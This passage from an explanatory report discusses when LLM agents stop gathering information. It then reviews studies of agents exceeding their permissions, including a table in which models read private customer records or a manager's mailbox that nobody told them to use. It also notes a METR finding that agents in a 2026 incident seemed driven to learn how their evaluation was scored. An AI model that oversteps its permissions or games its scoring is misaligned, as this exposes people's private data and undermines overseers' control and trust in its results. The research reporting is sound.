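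Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. It had enough information to answer many of the questions but kept searching until it ran out of permitted steps.

Telling the models more didn't solve the problem. When three small models were told they had eight steps, they mostly waited until the last one to answer. With 16 steps, they made about twice as many searches when the tool was failing, but got no more answers right. Adding the rule "answer after five useless results" to the prompt worked only partly. The rule worked reliably when the surrounding program enforced it, leaving the model no option but to answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate from 50% to 60% across six situations in which the tool worked, failed or recovered.

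Other models stop too soon. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a study called SeekBench found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also search too much, especially those trained to reason at length. Searching helped models answer questions that had answers, but made them less likely to say when a question had none. *CaRT* (2025) presents a way to train models to decide after each step whether to continue.

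When language models stop gathering information often doesn't depend on what another observation would be worth, though these results don't suggest that they always seek more. A designer therefore can't count on a low value of information to end a series of experiments. At the plant, extra searches would only take time, but extra district trials would expose more households.

### Looking beyond what they may see

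An agent can also exceed its permissions to get information. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its permissions, but where an unauthorised short cut looked useful. In one, an agent has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact's details, but it can also read private customer records and search a manager's mailbox, though nobody tells it to. The table shows results for five of the 13 models.

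| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its permissions | Completed it within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The more capable models exceeded their permissions more often, mostly by collecting too much data early in the task. Llama-4-Maverick rarely did so, but it also rarely completed the task. Exceeding permissions was usually unnecessary, since in 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without doing so.

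These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting and normally kept one only if a model gave in to the temptation in at least two of eight trial runs. Still, the pattern fits the argument that an agent ignores harms its goal leaves out, since an agent whose goal leaves out privacy has no reason to avoid searching a private mailbox for information. But the experiment doesn't show that the models reasoned this way.

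According to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents responsible for the July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by learning how their evaluation was scored. An agent that wants a high score can gain more from learning how scoring works than from learning any fact about the task.

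Agents may overstep their permissions less often when they consult the person they work for. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which covers 286 tasks based on documented cases, agents acted outside their permissions in 23.5% of cases under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved. The rate was 14.0% among agents that consulted the person before finishing the task, and 21.6% among those that didn't. Kosoy's agent would similarly hand a doubtful step to its advisor. But this is only a correlation, and agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overstep.
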